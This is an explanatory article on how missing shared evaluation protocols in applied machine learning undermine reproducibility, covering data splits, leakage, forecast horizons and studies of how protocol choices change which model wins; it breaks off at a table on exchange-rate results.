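# Missing standard benchmarks and evaluation protocols in applied machine learning, and what they cost in reproducibility

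## What is a shared evaluation protocol, and what is lost without one?

Applied machine learning uses programs that learn from data for practical tasks such as forecasting electricity demand, recommending films, and estimating a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Researchers in the field support their claims mostly with experiments. They propose a method, train it on past data, measure its errors on data not used in training, and report that it has lower error than older or simpler methods, called *baselines*.

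An *evaluation protocol* is the full set of choices that turn a trained model into a reported score, such as which records to keep, which months to hold back for testing and how to average the errors. A *benchmark* is a dataset, or a set of datasets, with a fixed task and a fixed protocol, which researchers use to compare methods. Without a shared protocol, readers can't directly compare the scores of groups working on the same task, and have to rerun every method to find out which is better.

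### From raw readings to a reported score

A model that forecasts how much electricity a set of customers will use could be tested on *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* (Trindade, 2015), which records the consumption of 370 clients in Portugal every 15 minutes from 2011 to 2014. The dataset is in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a *benchmark repository*, meaning a public place that keeps benchmark data, evaluation code or results for others to reuse. Clients who joined after 2011 show zero consumption until they joined. The hour skipped when the clocks go forward in March also shows as zero, and when they go back in October, one hour holds the consumption of two.

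The first choice is which version of the data to use. Two papers, for example, use different datasets called "Electricity", both drawn from the same source and covering 2012 to 2014. *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the forecasting neural network LSTNet, keeps 321 clients and uses hourly values. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasts with Autoregressive Transformation Models* (2021) keeps all 370 clients, then models a two-day window in June 2014.

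The next step is *preprocessing*, which is everything a researcher does to the raw data before training, such as selecting, filtering, filling gaps and rescaling. Trindade's readings are in kilowatts, and a user must divide each by four to get kilowatt-hours. A team that adds up the four readings in an hour without dividing will report squared errors sixteen times too large. Most teams also standardise the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *LagNet* (2026), a forecasting model, takes both figures from the training period alone. A team that computes them over the whole series introduces a mild form of *leakage*, in which information from the test data, or from the future, reaches the model during training or tuning.

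The *split* divides the data into parts for training, validation (on which researchers tune the model) and the final test. The LSTNet team split the series in date order, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the test. *Transformer Training Strategies for Forecasting Multiple Load Time Series* (2023) uses the same 321 clients with a 70/10/20 split. On three years of hourly data, both papers test on roughly the last seven months of 2014, but the later model trains on about 110 more days. Forecasters can also use *rolling-origin evaluation*, in which they test the model repeatedly from successive dates and usually refit it as they go.

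Then the researchers decide how far ahead to predict, the *forecast horizon*, and how many past time steps the model receives as input, the *look-back window*. The LSTNet paper predicts consumption 3, 6, 12 or 24 hours ahead and tunes the look-back window separately for each method that uses one, choosing the best length between 1 and 512 hours. *LagNet* follows a later convention, with a fixed window of 96 steps and horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. On hourly data, 720 steps is a month.

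A *metric* is the formula that turns predictions into a score. LSTNet used a correlation and the root relative squared error, which divides the model's error by the spread of the true values around their mean. LagNet uses mean squared error and mean absolute error on standardised data. If a team adds up errors in kilowatt-hours, a factory's errors far outweigh a restaurant's, but standardising each client's data first makes the two count about equally.

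Readers rarely see two further choices, the hyperparameter tuning and the random seed. *Hyperparameter tuning* is the search for the settings, such as learning rate or model size, with which a method works best. In the search ranges that the LSTNet team published, a simple linear baseline had 110 combinations to try, and the main version of the team's own network had at least 270. A larger model naturally has more settings, but more tries also mean more chances of a good result. The random seed fixes the arbitrary starting point of training. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained one small network from 1,000 random starts to fit a noisy curve, and tested it partly outside the range of its training data. The fits to the training data hardly differed, but the test error ran from about 29 to 185, with an average near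 67. A researcher who reported only the best run would describe that run accurately but mislead readers about the method.

### The score as a function

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write a benchmark score as an average of errors:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $D_e$ the evaluation data, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ the true answer, and $\ell$ the metric's measure of the distance between prediction and truth. Every choice in the electricity example enters somewhere. The data version, preprocessing, split and horizon settle what $D_e$ contains. The model $f$ depends on the method, and also on the training data, the tuning and the seed. Written out in full:

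$$\text{score} = F(\text{method, data version, preprocessing, split, horizon, metric, tuning budget, seed})$$

Two scores can therefore be used to compare two methods only if every argument of $F$ except the method is the same. For the tuning budget, this means giving each method an equal chance to find good settings, since different methods have different settings to find. One seed may happen to suit one method, so it makes sense to compare averages over several seeds; *LagNet* uses five.

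In an invented example, two papers forecast a town's electricity use one day ahead. The first proposes a method called Alder and tests it on April to June. The second proposes Birch and tests it on November to January. Both report the mean absolute error in megawatt-hours, and both include a crude baseline that predicts the previous day's consumption.

| Invented example | Spring test | Winter test |
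|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | not run |
| Birch | not run | 10 |
| Repeat yesterday | 10 | 16 |

Alder has the lower error, but winter was evidently harder to predict, and Birch improves more on the baseline, cutting the error by 37.5% compared with Alder's 20%. Neither comparison establishes which is better, because the published figures are consistent with either one having the lower error in both seasons. If Birch would score 7 in spring and Alder 12 in winter, Birch is better in both. If both would score 9 in those missing tests, Alder is better in both. Deciding between them requires filling in the empty cells, either by obtaining the rival's code or by rewriting it from the paper's description, which is called a *re-implementation*.

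In published research, many combinations of model and benchmark go unreported. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers on models that learn general-purpose features from satellite images. The papers used 401 different benchmarks, each an average of 2.6 times. Of the papers the team could check, 35% used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported the same model, benchmark, metric and broad type of test, and in 47 of these the figures differed by five points or more. For example, two papers tested the model CROMA on the same benchmark for mapping cashew plantations. One reported 30.1 and the other 62.2 on a 100-point measure of overlap between the predicted and the true map.

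The typical gap was much smaller, with a median of 0.1 points. Language models extracted the figures from the papers and one author checked the disagreements, so some entries may be wrong. The gaps also don't prove that anyone made a mistake. Corley and colleagues could not establish that the two CROMA papers matched in every detail of the test. The underlying problem is that a label such as "accuracy on benchmark X" specifies less of the protocol than readers assume. Readers choosing a model cannot tell which overlaps are harmless and which are bad.

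### The same number, the same finding, the better method

People who call for reproducible research may want different things, and they use the terms inconsistently. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) uses "replicability" for re-running the original code on the original data, and "reproducibility" for confirming the finding without them. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) uses the two words roughly the other way round. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a survey at a computing conference in which only 32% of respondents thought they could tell such terms apart. The plainest word is *reproduction*, which means obtaining a paper's reported result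 again, with or without the original code.

The narrowest aim of reproducibility is to get the same number again. This requires the original code, data and seed, and shows that the number came from that code. If the protocol has data leakage, the code will return the same inflated number every time. Desai and colleagues therefore argue that when an outsider re-runs an experiment without checking its correctness, this adds little reason to trust it.

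A finding can be reproduced without matching the original numbers exactly. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) defines degrees of reproducibility, in which a repeat may match the original's outcome, only the analysis that follows from it, or only the final interpretation. For example, if a paper concludes that weather data improve demand forecasts, another team can confirm this with its own code, even if its forecast errors differ somewhat from the original's.

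Comparing two methods is a separate task, which Raff and colleagues call model selection. It was the main topic of about a fifth of the 101 papers on scientific rigour that they reviewed, more than any other topic. Anyone who reproduced both invented papers perfectly by re-running their code would again get 8 for Alder and 10 for Birch, and would still not know which to use.

Methods can be compared fairly without their original numbers. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, re-implemented twelve methods that make predictions from hospital records and ran them in one framework on two hospital datasets. They warn that their versions may contain errors and that they did not consult the original developers. Each dataset had ten tasks written by experts and ten generated at random by a program, giving four settings. Between any two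 settings, 76% to 92% of the comparisons between methods came out the same. On single tasks, though, 8% to 17% of comparisons contradicted the overall ranking.

A ranking from one protocol may well hold under another, even though the scores do not carry over. But someone must first produce that ranking within a single protocol, and nobody has done so for Alder and Birch.

### Where shared protocols came from

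Freiesleben and Zezulka find the idea as early as 1959, in the doctoral work of Bill Highleyman, who studied the recognition of handwritten characters and mailed his dataset to other researchers. The practice took hold much later, through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the 1960s, DARPA-funded researchers had promised machine translation and machine vision within a few years and failed to deliver. After the resulting funding cuts, the agency's staff needed a way to judge whether a project was making progress. In the late 1980s they settled on the *common task framework*, or common task method, which combines a concrete problem, public data for building systems, and a test on data that the builders have not seen.

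Speech recognition adopted shared evaluation protocols early. Doddington recalls in *CSR Corpus Development* that DARPA's speech programme heavily emphasised shared collections of recordings and shared evaluation from the start. Pallett, of the US National Bureau of Standards, describes the tests of June 1988, which used a single subset of recordings for every type of system, one convention for transcribing each system's output, and one procedure for matching that output against the correct text. Laboratories with different recognisers now counted errors in the same way.

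Kutz and colleagues, following the statistician David Donoho, divide the method into public training data, competitors who share a task, and a referee who scores each entry on test data that nobody else can see. Later fields most often drop the referee. Long-horizon forecasting now has a fairly settled convention, as *LagNet* illustrates, but its test data are public and each team reports its own scores. Kutz and colleagues call such self-reporting "a flawed premise" because a team can retrain until it gets a lucky run, and their experiment with 1,000 starts suggests how this could happen.

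### Why applied fields often lack them

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA succeeded because it had the authority and money to make the framework the norm. Few applied fields have an organization with both.

Many researchers also cannot share their data. Ulmer and colleagues list privacy, law and storage requirements as reasons, and Corley and colleagues add satellite-sensor licences and rules on moving technology across borders. A referee can help to some extent by scoring entries on a private test set, but competitors still need data to train on.

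Another objection is that local needs differ. A hospital wants a model that works on its own patients, and a firm wants a chatbot that answers its own customers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes how teams that build applications on language models duplicate one another's work by writing their own tests, and how hard it is to agree on a benchmark that stays relevant to varied uses. The objection is serious, since a standard test can be the wrong test for a given user, but it explains less than it seems to. The two figures for CROMA come from one benchmark, so differing needs cannot account for the gap between them. In Pollet and McDermott's hospital data, the methods ranked in much the same order on tasks that no clinician had chosen as on the experts' tasks. That evidence comes from two datasets, and Pollet and McDermott still consider clinically meaningful tasks essential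 for decisions about actual use.

Somebody also has to maintain a standard by fixing errors, numbering the versions and re-running the tests as new methods appear. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) concludes that the question of who maintains a benchmark and who pays for the computing "has no shared answer yet". Neglect causes problems even for tiny datasets. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) recount that several versions of the Iris data, measurements of 150 flowers that generations of students have used, circulated for years with different values, so published results on Iris are not necessarily comparable.

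Work on a shared protocol also brings little credit. Longjohn and colleagues describe a long habit in machine learning of treating work on data as mere engineering, while a new method that beats the best published score is enough for a paper. A researcher who spends a year agreeing on a data split with rival groups gets less credit than one who picks a convenient split and publishes. Corley and colleagues call the result a coordination failure for which no single laboratory is to blame, and say they contributed to it themselves.

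The satellite literature has so far not converged on shared benchmarks as it has matured. The number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect a growing number of papers, but the share of testing done on the most popular benchmarks has not grown since 2023.

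## How much does the way data are split change which model wins?

Two groups can use the same version of a dataset and the same metric but hold back different records for the final test, and that choice determines what the score measures. One test may measure how well a model fills gaps in last year's data, and another how well it predicts next year's. The model that is best at filling gaps may not be the best at forecasting.

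### What each kind of split tests

In a *random split*, researchers assign records at random, often 80% to training and 10% each to validation and test. The test score then measures how well a model predicts missing records from the same pool. That is useful to a film service that wants to guess the ratings its customers never entered. It is much less useful for forecasting electricity demand, because the model would have training readings from 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. when predicting a test reading from noon the same day, and would only have to interpolate.

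A *chronological split* trains a model on data up to some date and tests it on later data, so the score measures how well the model predicts the future from the past. But the score comes from a single test period, which may be unusual, and the model gets older during the test than it would at a firm that refits its forecaster every month.

Rolling-origin evaluation deals with both problems by moving the cut-off forward. A researcher trains on data up to the end of January and forecasts the first week of February, then trains up to the end of February and forecasts the first week of March, and so on, and averages the errors over all the rounds. The score describes a method together with its refitting schedule, rather than one trained model. Two years of monthly rounds take 24 training runs instead of one.

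Recommender researchers often use a per-user *leave-one-out* split. They hold back one interaction from each user, usually the latest, train on the rest, and check whether the model ranks the held-back item near the top of its suggestions. This tests every user and measures how well a model predicts a user's next choice from that user's history. But users stop at different times. The film-rating dataset MovieLens-20M covers about 20 years, so a model may train on ratings from the final year and then be tested on a choice somebody made in the first.

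A *grouped split* puts all records that belong together, such as all the scans of one patient, entirely in either the training data or the test data. The score then measures how well a model works on new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study of tissue images that made a claim about predicting gene mutations in new patients but had images of the same patients in both training and test data. But a clinic that follows a fixed set of patients for years could reasonably test on new scans of those same people.

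### Which splits researchers use, and what the labels leave out

Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, examined how 517 recommender-system papers published between 2001 and 2024 split their data. They found the papers through 11 survey articles, one for each subfield, all with at least 30 citations. About three quarters of the papers appeared in highly ranked venues, so the figures describe the better-known part of the literature. Because a paper may split each of its datasets differently, the team counted pairs of paper and dataset, 1,497 in all. The table gives the percentage of pairs using each type of split, for the whole collection and for six of the subfields. "Hold-out" means that the researchers reserved a fixed share or period of the data, and "temporal" means that they ordered the records by time.

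| | Random hold-out | Random leave-one-out | Temporal leave-one-out | Temporal hold-out | Fixed, inherited or custom | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 35.8 | 21.2 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| Collaborative filtering | 45 | 35 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Sequential | 5 | 5 | 75 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Session-based | 5 | 0 | 5 | 65 | 15 | 10 |
| Graph-based | 28 | 8 | 2 | 25 | 30 | 7 |
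| Multimodal | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Based on language models | 25 | 10 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The researchers ignored time in 57% of the pairs. Subfields split data differently, partly because their tasks differ. Collaborative filtering, which infers a user's taste from users with similar histories, mostly uses random splits. Sequential recommenders predict the next item in a history, and three quarters of their tests hold out each user's latest interaction. Session-based recommenders work on short visits to a shop or a news site, and are usually tested on the last days of the log. Recommenders built on language models have no standard split. Two recommender papers from different subfields may therefore report scores on the same film data but test quite different abilities.

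Only 3.7% of the pairs have no stated split, or one described too vaguely to reconstruct, but a stated split can also be ambiguous. Suppose Ana used a film service from 2018 to 2019 and Ben used it from 2018 to 2023. A researcher who applies a "temporal 80/20 split" to each user separately tests Ana on films she chose in late 2019, with a model that has learned from Ben's choices in 2021. Another researcher might use the same term for cutting the whole log at one date in 2022, which leaves Ana out of the test set.

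Mancino and colleagues list further choices that the usual labels leave open. A researcher may draw the validation data at random from the training period, and may or may not remove test users and items that never occur in training. "Leave-one-out" can mean holding out a random interaction or the latest one. In 8.4% of the pairs, researchers reused a partition that came with the dataset or with an earlier paper. Testing on the same records makes scores easier to compare, but the rule that produced the partition is sometimes impossible to recover.

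### One cut-off date, several rankings

Even with a single cut-off date for all users, models can be tested in different ways. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these tests differ for models that predict a user's next item. The study split each of eight datasets, including film ratings, shop visits and music streaming, at the point by which 90% of the interactions had happened. The right answer for a user can then be the first interaction after the cut-off, the last, a random one, or all of them as a set. The study's reference was a more laborious method in which the model predicts each later interaction in turn and receives everything before it as input, much as it would in a running service.

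They trained about a hundred configurations of each of three neural models and compared the resulting rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of candidate pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for a complete reversal, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over the datasets, agreement with the reference was 0.91 for a random later interaction, 0.83 for the last one, 0.62 for the first, and 0.43 for the whole set. It was 0.71 for leave-one-out, which has no common cut-off.

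The figure for the first interaction is low because a cut-off date tends to fall between two of a user's visits, so the first item afterwards follows an unusually long break. In the music data, the median break before that item was about four days, compared with 14 seconds between interactions in general. Predicting the whole set is a different task from predicting the next item, and it could change which model won. On MovieLens-1M, the neural model SASRec+ came first of four methods under the reference and last when the team scored against the whole set.

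The case against leave-one-out is weaker than these correlations suggest. Among the best configurations of each method, which papers normally report, leave-one-out gave much the same order as the reference. On two of the eight datasets, both of Amazon product reviews, the order of methods did not change between splits. Still, leave-one-out can mislead a researcher who is choosing among many settings, and 77.3% of the 75 sequential-recommendation papers that Gusak and colleagues checked used it.

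The way data are split affects scores much more than rankings. On Amazon's beauty-product reviews, SASRec+ scored 0.059 under leave-one-out and 0.024 with a common cut-off and the last interaction as the answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Retraining the model on the combined training and validation data before the final test raised the second score by about half, to 0.037. Gusak and colleagues note that academic papers often skip this step or do not mention it.

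### Static split or rolling origin: forecasts of air pollution

In forecasting, researchers can isolate the effect of the split more cleanly, because they can score models under two protocols on the same days. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, did so for daily levels of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across. An earlier paper had reported that the ranking of three models at one Spanish monitoring station changed after a switch to rolling-origin evaluation. Monahan and da Silva wanted to know whether this was specific to that station.

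They used 425 European stations away from heavy traffic and industry, and 365 stations in the United States, with records from 2015 to 2023. At each station they compared *persistence*, which repeats the last observed value, with SARIMA, a classical statistical model of trends and seasons, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They fixed the models' settings in advance, without tuning. In the static split, they trained each model once, on the first 75% of the data that preceded the test period. In the rolling-origin protocol, they refitted the models every month. Under both, the models forecast one to seven days ahead from the start of each month in the last two years of the record.

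#### The Protocol Sensitivity Score

To measure how far a ranking moves, Monahan and da Silva rank the models at each horizon under both protocols and compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The *Protocol Sensitivity Score* (PSS) of a station is the average shortfall from perfect agreement:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(1-\tau_h\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of horizons, seven in this study, and $\tau_h$ is Kendall's tau at horizon $h$. With three models there are three pairs to compare, so only four values are possible at any one horizon:

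| Pairs in reversed order | $\tau_h$ | $1-\tau_h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the static split ranks XGBoost first, SARIMA second and persistence third at every horizon. Rolling-origin evaluation gives the same order at three horizons, but at the other four it puts SARIMA ahead of XGBoost. The score is then

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{3\times 0 + 4\times \tfrac{2}{3}}{7} = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.38$$

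The best model differs at four of the seven horizons, a majority, so Monahan and da Silva also count this station as a *winner change*. If SARIMA and persistence had swapped places instead, the PSS would still be 0.38, but the winner would be the same. Half the PSS is the share of pairwise comparisons that reverse. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half the pairs on average, giving a PSS of 1.

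#### What changed, and how much of it was noise

The mean PSS was 0.801 in Europe and 0.772 in the United States, which means that switching protocol reversed about 40% of all pairwise comparisons between models. Unrelated rankings would be expected to differ on 50%. The winner changed at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. These percentages are considerably uncertain because neighbouring stations behave alike, and the 95% interval for the European one is 22.1% to 47.6%.

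Some of these changes in the winner could be ordinary instability that would appear in any repeated test. Monahan and da Silva therefore varied small details within each protocol, refitted every model, and scored the new forecasts on the same days as before. They moved the end of the static training period by one or three months and shifted the monthly refitting dates by fifteen days. The table shows the share of stations where the winner changed. It includes a second run with nine models, which added more statistical methods, another tree-based method and a seasonal version of persistence.

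| | Static versus rolling origin | Rolling origin, refitting dates moved | Static, end of training moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 3 models | 35.3% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| United States, 3 models | 31.5% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Europe, 9 models | 60.2% | 22.8% | 27.2% |
| United States, 9 models | 67.4% | 27.4% | 16.2% |

With three models, the effect of the protocol is far larger than the noise. In Europe, the mean PSS between protocols was about 3.5 times the mean PSS from moving the refitting dates (0.230) and 11 times that from moving the training period (0.072). Even when Monahan and da Silva combined the rankings from up to 15 slightly different runs of one protocol, the winner differed from the other protocol's winner at about a third of the stations.

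With nine models the winner changed more often, but the noise rose too, and moving the refitting dates by two weeks changed the winner at more than a fifth of the stations. Part of the rise is due to chance, since two winners picked at random match one time in three with three models but only one time in nine with nine. The mean PSS fell in Europe, to 0.540, because the weak models stayed near the bottom under both protocols while several good ones were in contention for first place. Published comparisons often include nine or more methods, and their readers care mostly about first place.

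Most of these changes in winner were between models whose accuracy was hard to distinguish with the available data. Each station supplied at most about two dozen forecasts per horizon. Monahan and da Silva detected a statistically significant difference in accuracy between models at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and rankings moved less there (a mean PSS of 0.624, against 0.844 elsewhere). With three models, the static split's winner could be confidently rejected at most horizons, based on the rolling-origin results, at only one station (0.24%). They reasonably attribute this low figure to the weakness of the statistical test on such short series, but it also means that the study seldom shows a protocol selecting a clearly worse model. A paper that names the model with the lowest error as the winner will often name a different one under a different split, though following its advice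 may sacrifice little accuracy.

#### Were the static models simply out of date?

The rankings might have differed between the static and rolling-origin splits only because some models lose more accuracy than others when their training data are old. At the median European station, the static split's training data ended 637 days before the test period began, whereas the rolling-origin models had data right up to each forecast.

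Monahan and da Silva tested this by repeating the European analysis with static training that ran up to the start of the test period. The mean PSS fell only from 0.801 to 0.773, so the initial gap explains little of the effect. This check doesn't fully rule out staleness, because the static models were still not refitted during the two-year test. By the end, their newest training data were two years old, while the rolling-origin models were never more than about a month behind. That difference is part of how the two protocols work, so a fair comparison could not remove it.

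#### How far the result carries

Monahan and da Silva then froze their procedure and ran it once on stations they had held in reserve. The winning model changed at 20.3% of 271 further background stations and at 23.1% of 520 stations near traffic or industry. These rates are lower than in the main sample but still several times the noise they had measured there with three models. The Spanish station that had prompted the study was among the more stable ones, with no change of winner. When they reran the original comparison on the European archive's version of that station's data, the reported reversal did not reappear.

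The study covers one pollutant and a few mostly classical models, so its percentages should not be applied to, say, neural forecasters of electricity demand. One result from an early version of the noise check is probably more general. Monahan and da Silva moved the refitting dates and let the scored days move with them, and the mean PSS was 0.721, nearly as high as between the two protocols. Testing on different days therefore changed the rankings almost as much as changing the protocol did. Two unrelated papers with different splits normally score their models on different days as well, so their winners may disagree more often than the 35.3% implies, at least when their test sets are as small as these.

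### When a different split is a wrong one

Both protocols in the PM10 study are legitimate. An agency that fits a model once and leaves it running should use the static ranking, and one that refits every month should use the rolling-origin ranking. Leakage, by contrast, produces scores that no user of the model could obtain in practice.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage in three families. In the first, researchers fail to keep training and test data apart. They may have no test set, have the same record in both sets, or use all the data for preprocessing or for selecting the most useful input variables before splitting it. In the second, the model receives an input it should not have, such as a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure. In the third, the test data do not match the claim. Training data may come from after the test period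 (temporal leakage), the same patients may appear in both sets, or the test sample may be unrepresentative. Pretrained models add another route for leakage, since their training data may already include public test data.

The mistake is easiest to miss in preprocessing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, and a researcher includes ten copies of each sick patient's record so that the model has more cases to learn from. If the data are then split at random, almost every sick patient in the test set also has a copy in the training set, and the model can score well by recognising individuals. Filling in missing values before the split causes a subtler leak, because the filled-in values carry information from the test records. For recommender data, Mancino and colleagues warn against computing item popularity, learned item descriptions or activity filters on the whole log. The remedy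 is to split first and estimate every such quantity on the training part alone, as *LagNet* does when it standardises.

Leakage can make one model falsely appear better than another. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers on predicting civil wars, published in leading political science journals, which had compared complex machine-learning models with logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All the papers that reported a clear advantage for the complex models had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and in two others, they had incorrectly reused an imputed dataset. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models no longer did substantively better than logistic regression.

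Their 2023 survey of reviews from 17 fields found 294 affected papers. They have since kept a running list on Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page. Its latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 publications that had looked for such errors. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews. One in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, almost a quarter of the 648, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

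Kapoor and Narayanan call their 2023 total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says a total of about 650 is probably "a vast underestimate". That is plausible, since nobody has searched most fields. But the list contains only reviews that found errors, so we cannot use it to estimate what proportion of all machine-learning papers have leakage.

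Whether a split leaks depends on what the paper claims. A random split of film ratings is sound if the aim is to fill in missing ratings, but it leaks if the paper claims to predict what people will watch next. For the 57% of recommender tests that ignored time, we can't tell from the split label alone which case applies.

### What happens when researchers enforce chronology

Research on *cascades*, the chains of reposts or citations that follow a post or a paper, offers a direct test. The task is to forecast a cascade's further growth from its early part, yet most researchers in the field have split the cascades at random. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared seven models under three splits. The first was the usual random split. For the second, a chronological split, they divided the calendar into four equal windows, trained the models to predict the second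 window from the first, and tested them on predicting the fourth from the third. The third and strictest split used the same windows but also grouped the data by user, so that no user appeared in both training and test data.

On citation data from the journals of the American Physical Society, CasFlow had the lowest error under the random split, 1.058 on a logarithmic scale. CasTemp, which Peng and colleagues built themselves, was just behind with 1.066. Under the chronological split, CasTemp won with 1.924, while CasFlow fell to fifth place with 2.659. CasTemp also won under the strictest split. Every model's error on the citation data was 38% to 151% higher with chronology enforced.

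This is good evidence that a random split can hide a large difference between two models, but it doesn't establish a general rule. The winner changed on only one of four datasets, and there the random split had put the top two within 1% of each other. On the other three, CasTemp won under every split, although at least one of the runners-up changed each time. The new winner is the team's own model, and the team ran the competing models with their published settings, which may not suit a chronological test because the field mostly uses random splits.

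The two protocols also set different prediction tasks, so the higher errors don't measure leakage alone. In the random split, each cascade's clock starts when the cascade does, while in the chronological split all cascades share the same calendar windows. On the Twitter data, six of the seven models had lower errors under the chronological split than under the random one. A reader therefore cannot correct an old random-split score by adding a standard allowance for leakage.

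## How do forecast horizons, input lengths and the choice of datasets change the winner?

Two teams that split a series at the same date can still run different tests, because they may differ in how far ahead they forecast, how much of the past each model sees, and which datasets they include. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested a fixed set of forecasting methods on data from a working online marketplace, changing one evaluation choice at a time to see how the winner changed. They argue that the set-up of a benchmark often affects which method comes first more than the methods themselves do. Larger studies on public datasets suggest the same, and their results are detailed enough to trace why.

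### Cutting a series into windows

Forecasting models learn from *sliding windows*. The researcher lays a frame over the series, gives the model the first part as input, has it predict the rest, then moves the frame one step along and repeats. The input part is the look-back window, of length $L$, and the predicted part is the horizon, of length $H$. With ten hourly readings, a look-back of four and a horizon of two, the frame fits in five positions:

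| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | in | in | in | in | **out** | **out** | | | | |
| Window 2 | | in | in | in | in | **out** | **out** | | | |
| Window 3 | | | in | in | in | in | **out** | **out** | | |
| Window 4 | | | | in | in | in | in | **out** | **out** | |
| Window 5 | | | | | in | in | in | in | **out** | **out** |

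A series of $T$ readings yields $N = T - L - H + 1$ windows. The usual score averages the squared errors over all of them:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N H C}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(y_{n,h,c}-\hat{y}_{n,h,c}\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the forecast, and $C$ the number of variables in the dataset, which forecasters call *channels*.

Changing either length changes which errors go into this average. Raising the horizon to four leaves only three windows and adds errors three and four steps ahead, which are usually larger. Raising the look-back to six instead moves the first forecast to reading 7, so the model never has to predict readings 5 and 6. Teams can avoid this by starting the earliest inputs before the test period, so that every model predicts the same readings.

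Most long-term forecasters, including *SteerCast* (2026), use the same four horizons as *LagNet* (96, 192, 336 and 720 steps) and report the average across them. Practice varies elsewhere. In *TSPP*, a benchmarking tool from Nvidia, Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023) forecast the Electricity data 24 hours ahead from the previous 168 hours. In finance, most comparisons test a single horizon, according to *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026).

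The convention also defines horizons in steps rather than time. The four horizons run from four days to a month on hourly datasets such as Electricity, but from 16 hours to five days on Weather, which has a reading every ten minutes. A model's "long-term" average therefore measures quite different abilities on the two datasets.

### One horizon more or less

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks to find good settings. They conclude that slight changes to the set-up are enough to undermine the belief that each new model improves on the last. The preprint, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), covers the same 14 datasets and five leading models: DLinear, a simple linear model; PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer, which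 are Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models; and TimeMixer, a simpler network that combines the series at several time scales.

The team gave each model 40 trials to find good settings. Each trial used one of four look-back windows (96, 192, 336 or 720 steps), one of four learning rates, up to four layers and one of six model sizes, for 384 possible combinations. For TimeMixer they allowed only 192 combinations, because its larger versions needed too much memory. They then trained each model with its best settings from three random seeds.

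On ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electrical transformer, the best model depends on the forecast horizon. At 96 steps, DLinear and TimeMixer tie for the lowest mean squared error, 0.370, and PatchTST is fourth with 0.380. At 720 steps, PatchTST has the lowest error, 0.438, and DLinear has the highest, 0.561. PatchTST also has the lowest average error over the four horizons, so a grid operator who used that average to choose a model for forecasting four days (96 steps) ahead would pick the fourth-best one, though its error is only 0.010 above the lowest.

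The averages are also unstable. When the team averaged results over a subset of six datasets, leaving out one horizon at a time, three different models won. DLinear won when they left out 336 steps, but only because of Exchange, a dataset of daily exchange rates for eight countries. Exchange alone also has three winners. The table gives average squared errors on Exchange, calculated from the preprint's full results. It omits TimeMixer, which had at least one failed training run at 336 steps.

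| Exchange data | All four horizons | Without 96 | Without 192 | Without 336 | Without 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
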